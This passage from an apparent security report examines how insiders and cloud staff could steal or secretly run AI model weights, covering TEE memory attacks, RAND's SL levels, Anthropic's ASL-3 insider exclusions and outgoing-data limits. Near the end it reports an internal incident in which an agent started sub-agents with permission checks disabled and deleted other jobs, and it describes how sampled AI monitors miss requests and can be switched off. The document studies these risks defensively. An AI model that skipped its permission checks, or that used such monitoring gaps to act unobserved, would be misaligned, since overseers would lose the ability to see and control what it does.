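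Encryption therefore protects a developer from hypervisor engineers roughly as promised. The manufacturers promise protection from data center technicians only while the hardware is off. For the rest, the developer has to rely on the building's physical security, the contract and its own inspections.

NVIDIA's white paper, updated two months before TEE.fail became public, sets a more ambitious goal of preventing devices on the GPU connection or the DDR memory from leaking data or code. It excludes only "sophisticated physical attacks". But NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect main memory, and they do not promise protection against such devices, so a buyer should go by the weakest promise among its suppliers.

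### Would anyone notice?

Defenders of confidential computing in the cloud answer that an attack shown in a laboratory still requires access to a guarded building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer whose company uses TEEs, makes this case well, citing armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical control at Google's data centers. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, install it on a live system and retrieve the data, and each step could leave a trace or alert a colleague.

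This argument is strong for outsiders but weaker for technicians, who pass the guards every day and have good reasons to open servers. According to the same post, WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, and a memory replacement could take as long. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians and contractors among the people who could carry out their attack, along with anyone who tampers with hardware during delivery. Tampering during delivery happens before the hardware reaches the data center, so the cameras there would not record it.

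Detection has also become harder. Earlier DDR5 devices were bulky and slowed the memory down, which an attentive operator might have noticed. The DDRop board is compact, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The rest of the attack is software, so the attacker doesn't have to return to the rack except to retrieve the device.

A technician still needs control of the host's software, and many providers give that control to different people. If a site has 20 technicians and 20 host administrators, and we use Nevo's illustrative 98 percent confidence in each person, the chance of at least one bad technician is about 33 percent. The chance of at least one bad person in each group is about 11 percent, and those two would still have to find each other. The benefit of separating these roles disappears if the technician also has a BMC password that can start the server with other software,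 or if one support engineer can both log in to hosts and order repairs.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. That is mildly reassuring, but a victim of DDRop might see no sign of an attack and so not report one.

Alarms would help most if they affected whether keys were released. Google says its machines can wipe their data when sensors detect suspicious events, such as an opened case. A developer could go further and have its key service withhold keys from any server whose case has been opened until a second person has inspected the memory slots. This would delay some repairs, but an attacker who got through the door would also have to get past the inspection.

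### Tying attestation to a known site

An ordinary attestation identifies the processor and the software but not the building they are in. According to the TEE engineer's post, Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so someone could run it in a basement on genuine Intel hardware and get an attestation that looks as if it came from Google's cloud. Site-bound attestation adds a signed statement of who has custody of the machine.

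According to the same post, AWS and Microsoft were already signing such statements. Google was doing so for a service that runs customers' containers but not for its standard protected virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on that. Intel had specified a way for any operator to endorse particular processors but had not released the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent. A volunteer project called Proof of Cloud instead sends people to confirm where individual processors are, which is slow.

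According to the post, Nitro does not itself encrypt memory, so it doesn't help against an AWS insider with physical access. An attestation signed by AWS therefore doesn't mean the memory is safe from Amazon's technicians. This matters for the copies of Claude on Amazon's Mantle, whose protection relies partly on attestation.

Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which the customer lists the individual processors that may receive secrets. An AI developer could build this list as machines arrive at a site and have its key service reject all others. A signing key stolen from a processor elsewhere would be useless. If the developer suspected a listed Intel machine, the operator could reset the machine's identity under Intel's scheme, which would invalidate the old endorsement.

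A secret can also be sent to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a way to divert connections to a compromised machine after the client had checked a legitimate one through remote attestation. They tried seven methods of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw is in one widely used protocol and may not affect every key service, but a developer should test its own for it.

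None of this stops a technician at the approved site. The tampered machine is on the list and in the right building, so its attestation gives the correct location. The main effect of site-bound attestation is that attackers need access to particular machines and can't prepare the attack just anywhere, but guards still have to control that access.

### Better hardware

Lasting protection requires new processors, because the memory encryption is part of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to add trusted connections to other devices and encryption that resists quantum computers, which are useful but address different weaknesses. In November 2026, AMD announced chips designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*.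 These chips belong to AMD's Versal line, which is separate from its server processors.

This weakness may be easier to avoid on AI servers than on other servers. If the GPU could obtain the weights' key itself, the weights could stay encrypted in main memory and become readable only inside the GPU's package. The draft SL5 standard calls for accelerators that can block access by the host without relying on the host's processor, which would make this possible. The key service would still need to verify that it was sending the key to the right GPU, since TEE.fail succeeded by borrowing another GPU's attestation. Such hardware is not yet available, and the servers already in use will remain vulnerable for as long as they run.

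### One technician or the whole company

The table compares how much the two main defenses help against different attackers when the developer rents the machines and controls the key service.

| Attacker | Guarded building | Attestation tied to listed machines |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a signing key from a processor of their own | No help | Blocks the forged attestation |
| Technician acting alone | Cameras, alarms and inspections may expose the device | Little help, but the technician also lacks control of the host |
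| Technician and host administrator together | The same, unless they can also explain the repair | Little help |
| Provider's management | Little help, because management directs the guards and holds the records | Little help if the provider compiles the list |

Management can combine the two roles by giving orders. It can schedule the repair, switch off the alarm and tell the guards to expect a visitor. A government could also compel the provider to give it access, as De Meulemeester and colleagues note. An operation like this involves more people than a lone theft, and any of them might talk. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, argued in a passage the TEE engineer quotes that ordering such a theft makes no business sense for a cloud company, because one whistleblower could destroy the business. That risk deters a company that profits from its customers' trust, but less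 so if the customer's model is worth more than that business.

In a developer's own data center, senior managers may not need to physically attack the memory to get the model weights. They can direct the people who approve software and release keys, which would be easier.

### A test in a working data center

The published attacks show that the hardware can fail, but not how often someone could get a device into a working AI data center and keep it there. A red-team test, in which hired specialists attack a site with its owner's permission, could measure this. The testers could install harmless dummy devices using an ordinary technician's badge and repair tickets, first alone and then with help from a host administrator. The report should give the number of attempts, how long each device stayed in place, which record exposed it and whether the key service kept releasing keys to the machine.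 No cloud provider or AI developer appears to have published such a test.

Encryption on rented machines would be a reasonable defense against individual technicians if staff found nearly every planted device within hours, but the case for purpose-built sites would be much stronger if devices stayed in place for weeks. Researchers would also need to repeat their attacks on the newest AI servers, because the published results cover Intel and AMD processors, while NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks use processors NVIDIA designed itself.

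## How RAND's security levels treat insiders with infrastructure access

Until somebody runs such tests, outsiders have to judge a developer's defenses mainly by the measures it has adopted. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* offers a scale of five security levels for this, which some AI developers cite in their pledges.

RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, about which attackers could use each method and which defenses would stop them. Each security level corresponds to a class of attacker, and RAND defines each class by the size of a single operation.

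| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider |
| SL4 | Leading state institutions in most of their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
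| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion |

RAND is less confident about SL5, the top level, than about SL4. It says an SL4 system can "likely" stop the attackers it is designed for, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. The table gives their estimates for methods that involve insiders, suppliers or physical access.

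| Method | Criminals or insiders | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe or persuade an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Get a recruit hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reach a sensitive machine in person | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Go through a vendor with access to information | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Find a less secure copy of the data | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
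| Defeat physical hardware security | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

These figures are for one operation against an average technology company with SL1 defenses, plus any specific defense that the method has to overcome. Success means getting a useful step closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. The figures are rough averages, and RAND notes that opinions varied widely on physical access, suppliers and recruiting employees.

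At least one estimate looks too low for today's servers. The experts gave a criminal group with $1 million little chance of defeating physical hardware security, but researchers have since broken the protection of server TEEs with equipment costing under $1,000. The estimate was partly about dedicated security devices, which may be harder to defeat.

Using these estimates, RAND generally placed a defense at the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding with the method that defense counters, then adjusted the placement with the experts. Defenses against bribery therefore begin at SL3. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

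### Who counts as an insider

RAND's definition covers "insider threats within the organization" who have "significant access to sensitive organization resources", and its example is a senior member of the research team. RAND assumes that these insiders have much less money and expertise than a ten-person criminal team.

On a plain reading, this includes an AI developer's own storage and cluster administrators, but not a cloud provider's hypervisor engineers or a vendor's repair staff, because they work for another organization. RAND treats these outside staff as a supply chain risk, so a lab could meet the SL3 definition for its own employees without covering many of the people who run its rented machines. The SL3 measures partly fill this gap by requiring any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material to have security comparable to the lab's own.

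The definition doesn't exclude executives, but RAND discusses them mainly as people an outsider might pay or pressure for access. A chief executive who secretly uses the model for personal ends doesn't fit that description. RAND does address misconduct by senior officials in one SL4 measure, under which employees learn how to contact an outside body, such as the FBI, to report suspected illegitimate access that involves a senior official.

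The report covers only the stealing, copying or imitating of weights, so even SL5 provides no assurance against unapproved jobs. Some of the report's measures would still help. At SL3, every interface to sufficiently capable models should be monitored, and at SL4 the logs go through a data diode to a separate network where nobody can edit them. But RAND doesn't assess whether a senior insider could run the model in secret.

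### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require beneath the application

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the main additions that could restrain an infrastructure insider.

| Layer | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A few central locations; dedicated machines; at most 20 people able to make copies | Physically separate protected setups | An isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |
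| Host software and memory | Interfaces that resist copying; frequent comparison with a trusted configuration | Confidential computing; simple, specialized hardware for every outside connection | No remote connections to the isolated network except for critical production uses |
| Firmware and hardware supply | Reputable suppliers; critical updates on production machines within a week | Source-code audits of all hardware | A short list of vetted suppliers; formal verification of key components |
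| Building | Two locked doors or guarded checkpoints; routine sweeps for unauthorized devices | Further approval even for two people entering together; no phones or laptops | Armed guards; frequent inspections for altered hardware |
| Outgoing data | A limit for some researchers who run their own code | A hardware limit, such as 5 percent of the weights' size per year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
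| People | Background checks; screening every six months for those with access | Vetting modeled on the US program for nuclear weapons staff | Nobody works alone |

SL3 restricts administrators less in practice than its wording suggests. RAND says that even authorized users should have no direct way to read the weights. A researcher might instead use a small set of approved functions, or run any code on a machine that limits how much data can leave. At RAND's suggested quota of one gigabyte per month, a researcher would need about 130 years to copy a model the size of Kimi K3. But on an ordinary server, the host's administrator can bypass the interface and its quota by reading the weights directly from memory.

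Confidential computing would block that route, but RAND doesn't require it until SL4. In mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production use on GPUs. Cloud companies now sell it, and Cohere uses it to serve its models, so a developer aiming for SL3 has less reason to wait until SL4 to adopt it.

SL3's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights has a similar weakness. With Nevo's illustrative 98 percent confidence in each person, a group of 20 has a 33 percent chance of including at least one thief. RAND also requires several people to approve each copy, and the chance that the group includes at least two thieves is only 6 percent. But if the lab counts 20 authorized engineers and forgets 30 storage and cluster administrators who could copy the files without approval, any of those 30 could act alone, and the chance that they include at least one thief is about 45 percent. The limit is useful only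 if the lab counts everyone technically able to make a copy.

A data center technician faces few obstacles at SL2, because the guards at a standard cloud site are enough to meet that level. SL3 adds locked doors, but a technician with a repair ticket can get through them. It also adds sweeps for unauthorized devices, which RAND suggests doing about once a month. A device like DDRop takes minutes to install, so it could operate between sweeps. SL4 would make installation much harder by requiring further approval for entry and banning electronic devices near the machines. At SL5, a second trusted person is always present and inspections are roughly weekly.

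RAND's security levels are hardest to apply to a cloud provider's employees. At SL3, RAND says that no third-party service may have access to the weights, but it also allows the lab to store them with a cloud provider on a network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud. These rules are consistent only if the provider can store the weights without its staff being able to read them. That depends on who controls the keys and the hosts, which RAND doesn't specify at this level. SL4 is clearer because it never allows third parties access to the weights or to the protected setup around them.

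The measures from SL2 up don't mention hypervisors or BMCs by name. SL3 stops a lab from sharing physical machines with other companies, which removes the risk from other customers on the same hypervisor but not from the engineers who run it. At SL4, every connection to the outside must go through hardware that accepts only simple requests to use or train the model. That should rule out a remote BMC session from outside the protected setup. But a whole data center can count as one setup, and administrators inside it would still have their management network.

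Some experts also warned RAND's researchers that even in systems with several layers of protection, individuals in operations or legal departments may have emergency "break glass" access to the encryption keys. Under SL3, nobody should be able to bypass the two-person rule for security-relevant code, which seems incompatible with an emergency option like Google's for running unreviewed programs. SL5 is the only level at which RAND forbids any alternative way to recover a lost key and tells the lab to leave a system down rather than break a security rule to repair it.

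### An insider with outside help

RAND's scale is most ambiguous about an administrator recruited by a foreign intelligence service, who combines an insider's access with a state's expertise. RAND grades attackers by staff, time and money, and places insiders at SL3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal group. But SL4 attackers explicitly include specialists in human intelligence, so a state's recruitment of an administrator belongs at SL4 or SL5. A lab can therefore truthfully claim SL3, including protection against "insider threats", and still be unprepared for an insider recruited by a state.

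The scale also doesn't distinguish insiders by what they can reach. A researcher who queries the model and an engineer who controls its hosts both count as insiders, but the engineer has access beneath many of the controls meant to stop the researcher. SL3 requires outside testers to attack the system with an employee's credentials. If they get a researcher's account, they may conclude that the interfaces restrict researchers properly and learn nothing about what the storage team can reach. A better test would use the accounts of a storage administrator, a host administrator and someone who controls the BMCs.

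RAND's assumption that insiders lack expertise has also become less realistic. Anthropic's model found an 18-year-old firmware flaw from the code alone, and employees of an AI lab may have access to models at least as capable. With such a model, a dishonest administrator may be able to find a way around a control without the help of ten experienced professionals.

To guard against surprises of this kind, RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail completely. This rule is sensible, but whether two layers are independent depends on who runs them. If the same cluster administrator can change both the storage permissions and the host configuration, those two controls count as only one layer against that administrator.

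### What RAND's later work adds

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. They consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack methods, six of them new. They kept the 2024 definition of an insider but clarified that someone with legitimate access acts without authorization if they pass the material to an unauthorized party. This helps in applying the definition to infrastructure staff, who often have permission to handle the files they might steal.

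They also treat former employees as a separate risk, which the experts thought even amateur attackers could exploit. A former administrator no longer has an account but may remember how the storage system works and which of its controls are weak. Another new method is elicitation, which means drawing information out of an employee in conversation. The experts consistently ranked recruitment, elicitation and similar approaches to people as their top concern.

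Limits on outgoing data do little to protect such know-how, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely instead on compartments that keep any one person from seeing everything. They add a formal insider program from the third security level up. The lab has to divide administrators' rights as well as researchers', because a backup administrator who can open every team's files makes the compartments much less useful.

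RAND adds that internal AI tools, such as a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase, could reveal material to employees who aren't allowed to see it. Whoever sets the assistant's permissions therefore needs the same scrutiny as a storage administrator.

### Untested benchmarks, cloud hosting and cost

Nobody has shown that a site with every SL3 measure would stop an insider. RAND based the levels on expert judgment about individual measures, and the experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself presents the lists as a rough guide to the minimum measures, expects them to need correction, and says they are not a compliance standard. They are reasonable for a lab choosing its next improvement, but they give an outsider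 little reason to treat "SL3" as a guarantee.

RAND suspected that SL4 was not feasible with standard cloud service, though a custom arrangement might work. At a minimum, the developer's hardware would need its own room. A lab that trains on several providers' standard services would probably have to move its most sensitive models before it could claim SL4.

Experts disagreed most about cost. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. For Kimi K3, a yearly limit of 5 percent of the size of its weights would be 78 gigabytes, or about 2.5 kilobytes a second. Applied to a whole data center, that limit would allow perhaps a dozen simultaneous answers, far too few for a public chatbot.

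RAND replies that well-designed interfaces can reduce the conflict between security and productivity, but concedes that much existing software for debugging models and studying how they work needs to read the full weights. It also doesn't specify which models need which level, so a lab could accept the burden of SL4 only for its most dangerous model.

### How far labs have come

In mid-2024, RAND listed eight urgent measures that it said were "not yet comprehensively implemented" at frontier AI organizations. Five of them belong to SL3: fewer people with access, hardened interfaces, insider threat programs, several layers of defense, and advanced testing by outsiders. This suggests that the leading labs as a group fell short of SL3 at the time. RAND relied on interviews rather than inspections and didn't grade individual companies, so some labs may have been ahead of others.

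Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were slightly more optimistic in 2026. They wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, and that labs could likely begin working on the third level now. They didn't audit any developers either. Together, the two reports are consistent with labs being somewhere between SL2 and SL3, with large uncertainty about any one company.

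Practice has changed since 2024. Anthropic limits uploads to slow the theft of weights, and the Amazon service that hosts some copies of Claude uses attestation. Both measures go beyond what RAND asks of every lab at SL3, so a developer can exceed its level on one layer while falling short on another. SL4 is harder to reach in full because RAND wants TEEs that resist physical attack, which Intel and AMD don't promise for their server processors. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being, but it now thinks proven technology is enough to reach SL5 at a site that only runs trained models. The SL5 Task Force doesn't expect labs to have that option until 2028 or 2029.

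## Whom AI developers' security commitments count as insiders

RAND includes insiders among the attackers that an SL3 system should stop. Anthropic's similarly named standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make certain weapons, but it commits the company to much less protection against insiders. Since May 2025, it has excluded theft by anyone inside the company who can get access to the systems that process the weights, a group that includes most of Anthropic's infrastructure insiders.

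### The footnote of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) says that ASL-3 models should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's employees, and states that attack many targets at once without new techniques. The policy excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with comparable resources.

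A footnote on employees divides insiders into basic and sophisticated. Basic insiders have no access to systems that process model weights, while sophisticated insiders have persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. ASL-3 covers basic insiders but excludes sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state.

"Sophisticated" therefore describes a person's access, not their skill. An expert hacker in the sales department would be a basic insider, while a storage administrator with no hacking experience would be a sophisticated one. The table applies the definitions to some typical jobs.

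| Person | Access to systems that process weights | Does ASL-3 promise protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic recruiter or salesperson | None | Yes |
| Anthropic researcher | On request | No |
| Anthropic storage or cluster administrator | Persistent | No |
| Anthropic employee working for a foreign state | Any | No |
| Cloud provider's hypervisor engineer or technician | Persistent or on request | Unclear |

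The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision. It took effect about a week before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, and critics asked whether Anthropic could have met the earlier wording. The company has not published enough about its security at the time for outsiders to tell.

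The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints the company's reasons. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. By this reasoning, the few employees able to steal a model make little difference to the risk. ASL-3 also applies to models that can automate some AI research. For those, Anthropic was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft.

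The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks because it is based on how many people might steal the weights, rather than how many could use them after a theft. A single thief who published the weights would make a copy without safeguards available to everyone. Anthropic could still be right that a jailbreak is much more likely than a theft, but that depends partly on how well it controls the people it excluded.

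Despite the exclusion, Anthropic must also protect privileged accounts. Criminals often break in by stealing an employee's login, and one who steals a cluster administrator's login can do whatever the administrator can. Criminal groups are still within ASL-3's scope, so Anthropic needs strong controls on these accounts even if it doesn't defend against the administrators themselves.

### Could a cloud executive take Claude's weights?

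Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so copies of the weights run on machines that other companies own. In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this put Anthropic in breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and he saw no exception for teams at those three companies. He wrote that such a team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines if a senior executive approved the operation.

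Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether this meant that no cloud provider could extract the weights even with its executives' support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote that the scenario was outside the policy's scope and that he didn't find it likely.

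These replies are consistent with each other because Anthropic can apply the same protections everywhere without promising that they would stop a host's management anywhere. But the argument mixed up what the policy said, whether such a theft is feasible and whether anyone would attempt it, and the evidence on each is different.

The wording supports Habryka's reading, since the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" and the policy covers partners' environments in a separate clause. RAND's report, which the policy cites as guidance, also describes insiders as people within the organization. Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and concluded that Karnofsky's reading was idiosyncratic. He was 75 percent confident that a neutral judge would agree with him.

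Karnofsky cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and argued that people with authorized access pose similar problems whoever employs them. The footnote also gives his position some support, because its test is access to "systems that process model weights", which a cloud provider's staff plainly have. Karnofsky said he had taken this to mean authorized access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around, he didn't know why the policy was worded that way.

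The difference changes how many people the exclusion covers. Habryka guessed that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access and thought most of those covered worked at Anthropic. Neither had a count. An authorized-access test would also leave out many of the people who matter most here, such as a hypervisor engineer who has no permission to read the weights but can read the server's memory.

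Habryka guessed there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three cloud companies had an espionage team capable of the job. His other figures were also personal guesses. Karnofsky thought that people who could log in to the same machines but weren't authorized to use the weights would find it quite difficult to get them out.

Later evidence supports each of them in part. An ordinary Amazon employee, with no way to log in to the servers, would struggle to get the weights. But a company's management can change a design that prevents logins, or order a physical attack on the memory, so it could probably get them from at least some machines if the employees involved kept quiet.

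Whether anyone would try to steal a competitor's weights is mostly a matter of judgment. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 percent that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He compared it to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, a fraud that a large company committed despite how much it stood to lose if caught.

He also gave an example of when stealing weights might be worth it in purely financial terms. Suppose that 30 percent of a company's value depends on having the best model, that stolen weights would raise its chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and that the chance of discovery is 10 percent. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent of the company's value, so the theft would be worth it if discovery would cost the company less than 30 percent of its value.

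The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that the theft would probably be a felony and could send executives to prison, so it was not an ordinary business calculation. He put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero. His argument is strong because the executives who would have to approve the theft would risk far more than their share of the company's gain. It applies less to a government that compels the company to cooperate, or to an employee acting alone.

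A lone technician at a cloud provider is a more ordinary threat than an executive's conspiracy, but the policy is no clearer about whether it covers the technician, who is not an espionage team and doesn't work for Anthropic. On Karnofsky's reading, the technician counts as a sophisticated insider and is therefore excluded. On Habryka's, the policy has no specific provision for this case, except that Anthropic must document how models in a partner's environment will meet the standard.

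### What changed in 2026

Karnofsky said he would argue for clarifying or revising this wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) kept the same test of access. Its security appendix still lists corporate espionage among the threats ASL-3 should stop, and still doesn't specify whether a supplier's employee can be an insider.

Anthropic's reason for excluding sophisticated insiders has changed. In 2025 it said that the risks did not warrant protection against them. In February 2026 it said that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both statements can be true, but the newer one is more useful to anyone relying on ASL-3 because it shows that Anthropic could not have promised that protection.

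The version of the policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, describes the argument a developer should be able to make about future models. This replaces the earlier lists of required controls, which Anthropic had come to consider too rigid. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, a developer should show that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring that apply to employees and contractors, including the chief executive.

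This standard covers the secret use of a model by its own developer's leaders, which RAND's levels leave out. Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry but says that whether Anthropic itself follows it may depend on what competitors do. It promises to delay development, if necessary, until it has a strong argument of this kind, but only while it is clearly ahead of every competitor. It also promises that if all its competitors have strong precautions, it will match them.

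The same recommendation calls for security roughly at RAND's SL4, with an exception relevant to the dispute with Habryka. Companies that accept a credible set of industry-wide safety rules would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft accepted such rules, a developer could meet the recommendation without defending its weights against either. This exception makes sense if the only concern is a reckless company getting a dangerous model, but safety rules don't remove the commercial reasons for stealing one.

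Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A security specialist's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that sophisticated insiders and states using newly discovered flaws remained out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. This is plausible because labs seem to be far from SL4, but no developer is well placed to know whether it is true of its competitors.

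The August report also explained why the problem is likely to get worse. Anthropic is adding machines at several providers, some with less mature security than others. Models are improving faster than defenses, which helps less skilled attackers. And as Anthropic makes Claude harder to misuse through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. The report also disclosed an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) considered ASL-3 inadequate for Model 2 because its theft would be "extremely bad".

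### Ten controls and the layers they reach

The February report lists ten notable controls for protecting weights. The table shows what each control acts on, and the last column gives inferences about what that control leaves open to an infrastructure insider.

| Control | Acts on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Network | Removed drives; secret use inside the network |
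| Second person's approval for access to weights | Permissions | Routes that need no request, such as reading a host's memory |
| Only approved software runs on employees' devices | Staff devices | Software on the servers |
| Hardware security keys for login | Credentials | Misuse by the key's rightful owner |
| Only approved devices can log in to systems with weights | Staff devices | Misuse from an approved device |
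| No writing of weights to outside storage | Cloud settings | Changes by people who control the settings; copies made beneath them |
| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Credentials | Anything that takes less than an hour, or a fresh login |
| Separation of networks | Network | Staff who work inside the sensitive network |
| Central logs with automatic alerts | Records | Activity that no connected log records |
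| Privileged actions only from approved network locations | Cloud settings | Staff at those locations |

Most of these controls would work against an outsider with a stolen password, but none is described as acting on a hypervisor, a BMC, firmware or the inside of a server. The hardware security keys are devices that employees use to log in. Network limits and central logs apply to lower layers than the other controls, but how low depends on which connections and machines they cover.

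Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's consent at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. ASL-3 excludes people who "can request" access as sophisticated insiders, which means that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop them, but this control still restrains them. It doesn't restrain a hypervisor engineer who copies a server's memory, because doing so requires no request.

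Firmware and hypervisors may be protected even though they aren't on the list. The list is a selection, and Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 new controls for ASL-3. The list also leaves out the attestation in Amazon's system for serving Claude.

Anthropic also requires companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including insider threat protections, audit logs, a second reviewer for code and an approval process for access to the models. This is the sentence in Anthropic's documents most relevant to a cloud provider's staff. It shows that Anthropic had considered them, but it doesn't specify how strict the protections must be or whether they cover technicians who physically handle the hardware.

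The 2025 document is more specific about Anthropic's own premises. Its examples of physical attacks are breaking into offices to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, and coercing employees. Its hardware measures are a short list of approved vendors and standard settings for laptops. That focus was reasonable for a company whose models ran in other companies' buildings, but the document gives little information about those buildings.

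According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls on the list, but removed the caveats from the public version without indicating which six controls they applied to. This is reasonable because a list of gaps would help attackers, but it means outside readers cannot rule out an important exception to any of the controls. At least 200 employees get the full report under the July policy.

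### How long a limit on outgoing data delays a thief

Of the ten controls, the limit on outgoing data depends least on trusting anyone. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time, until it would be very difficult to copy the weights out before someone noticed.

The delay is easy to calculate:

time to copy = size of the weights in bits ÷ permitted bits per second

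One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could transfer it in 80 seconds, too fast for anyone to react. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. An alert security team might well notice in that time, though a theft that began on a Friday evening would be over before most people returned to work. A limit of about 3 megabits per second would stretch the transfer to 30 days.

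Anthropic hasn't published its limits or the size of its models, so these figures show only what such a control can do. The limit has to apply to all exits together. If ten connections each allow 100 megabits per second and nobody adds up the traffic, the transfer takes a little over two hours instead of 22. Models that run at several cloud providers have many exits, and each provider's network engineers can change the equipment at that provider's exits.

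Carrying data out on a drive avoids the limit. A technician who takes ten minutes to carry a one-terabyte drive out of the building moves data at an average of about 13 gigabits per second, more than 100 times the speed of the slower connection.

### Model use that nobody logged

Anthropic's reports also include evidence of unapproved and unrecorded AI use inside the company. In one incident, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and nobody was monitoring those either. People discovered the incident when one of these agents deleted many other jobs.

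Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because there is no record. Nobody in this case was trying to steal or hide anything. Ordinary permissions, without access to the hypervisor or firmware, were enough to run powerful agents unobserved in one of the places where monitoring mattered most. Someone who wanted to use a model secretly might have taken more care not to delete colleagues' work.

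Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. But according to a passage quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's monitoring on the most sensitive clusters "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage".

Where the monitoring applies, it often covers only a sample. One of the company's two monitors, an AI model that reads requests and answers, checks 25 percent of the most consequential actions by common coding agents. For other internal requests that involve tools, it checks 0.2 percent. If it picks these at random, the chance that it would check at least one of an employee's requests is 18 percent for an employee who made 100 such requests and 86 percent for one who made 1,000. The monitor would still have to recognize the problem, and its main purpose is to catch misbehaving models rather than staff.

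Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find heavy misuse but a poor way to find a few important requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but describes them only in its unredacted version. An administrator who started a separate model server might bypass the monitors altogether.

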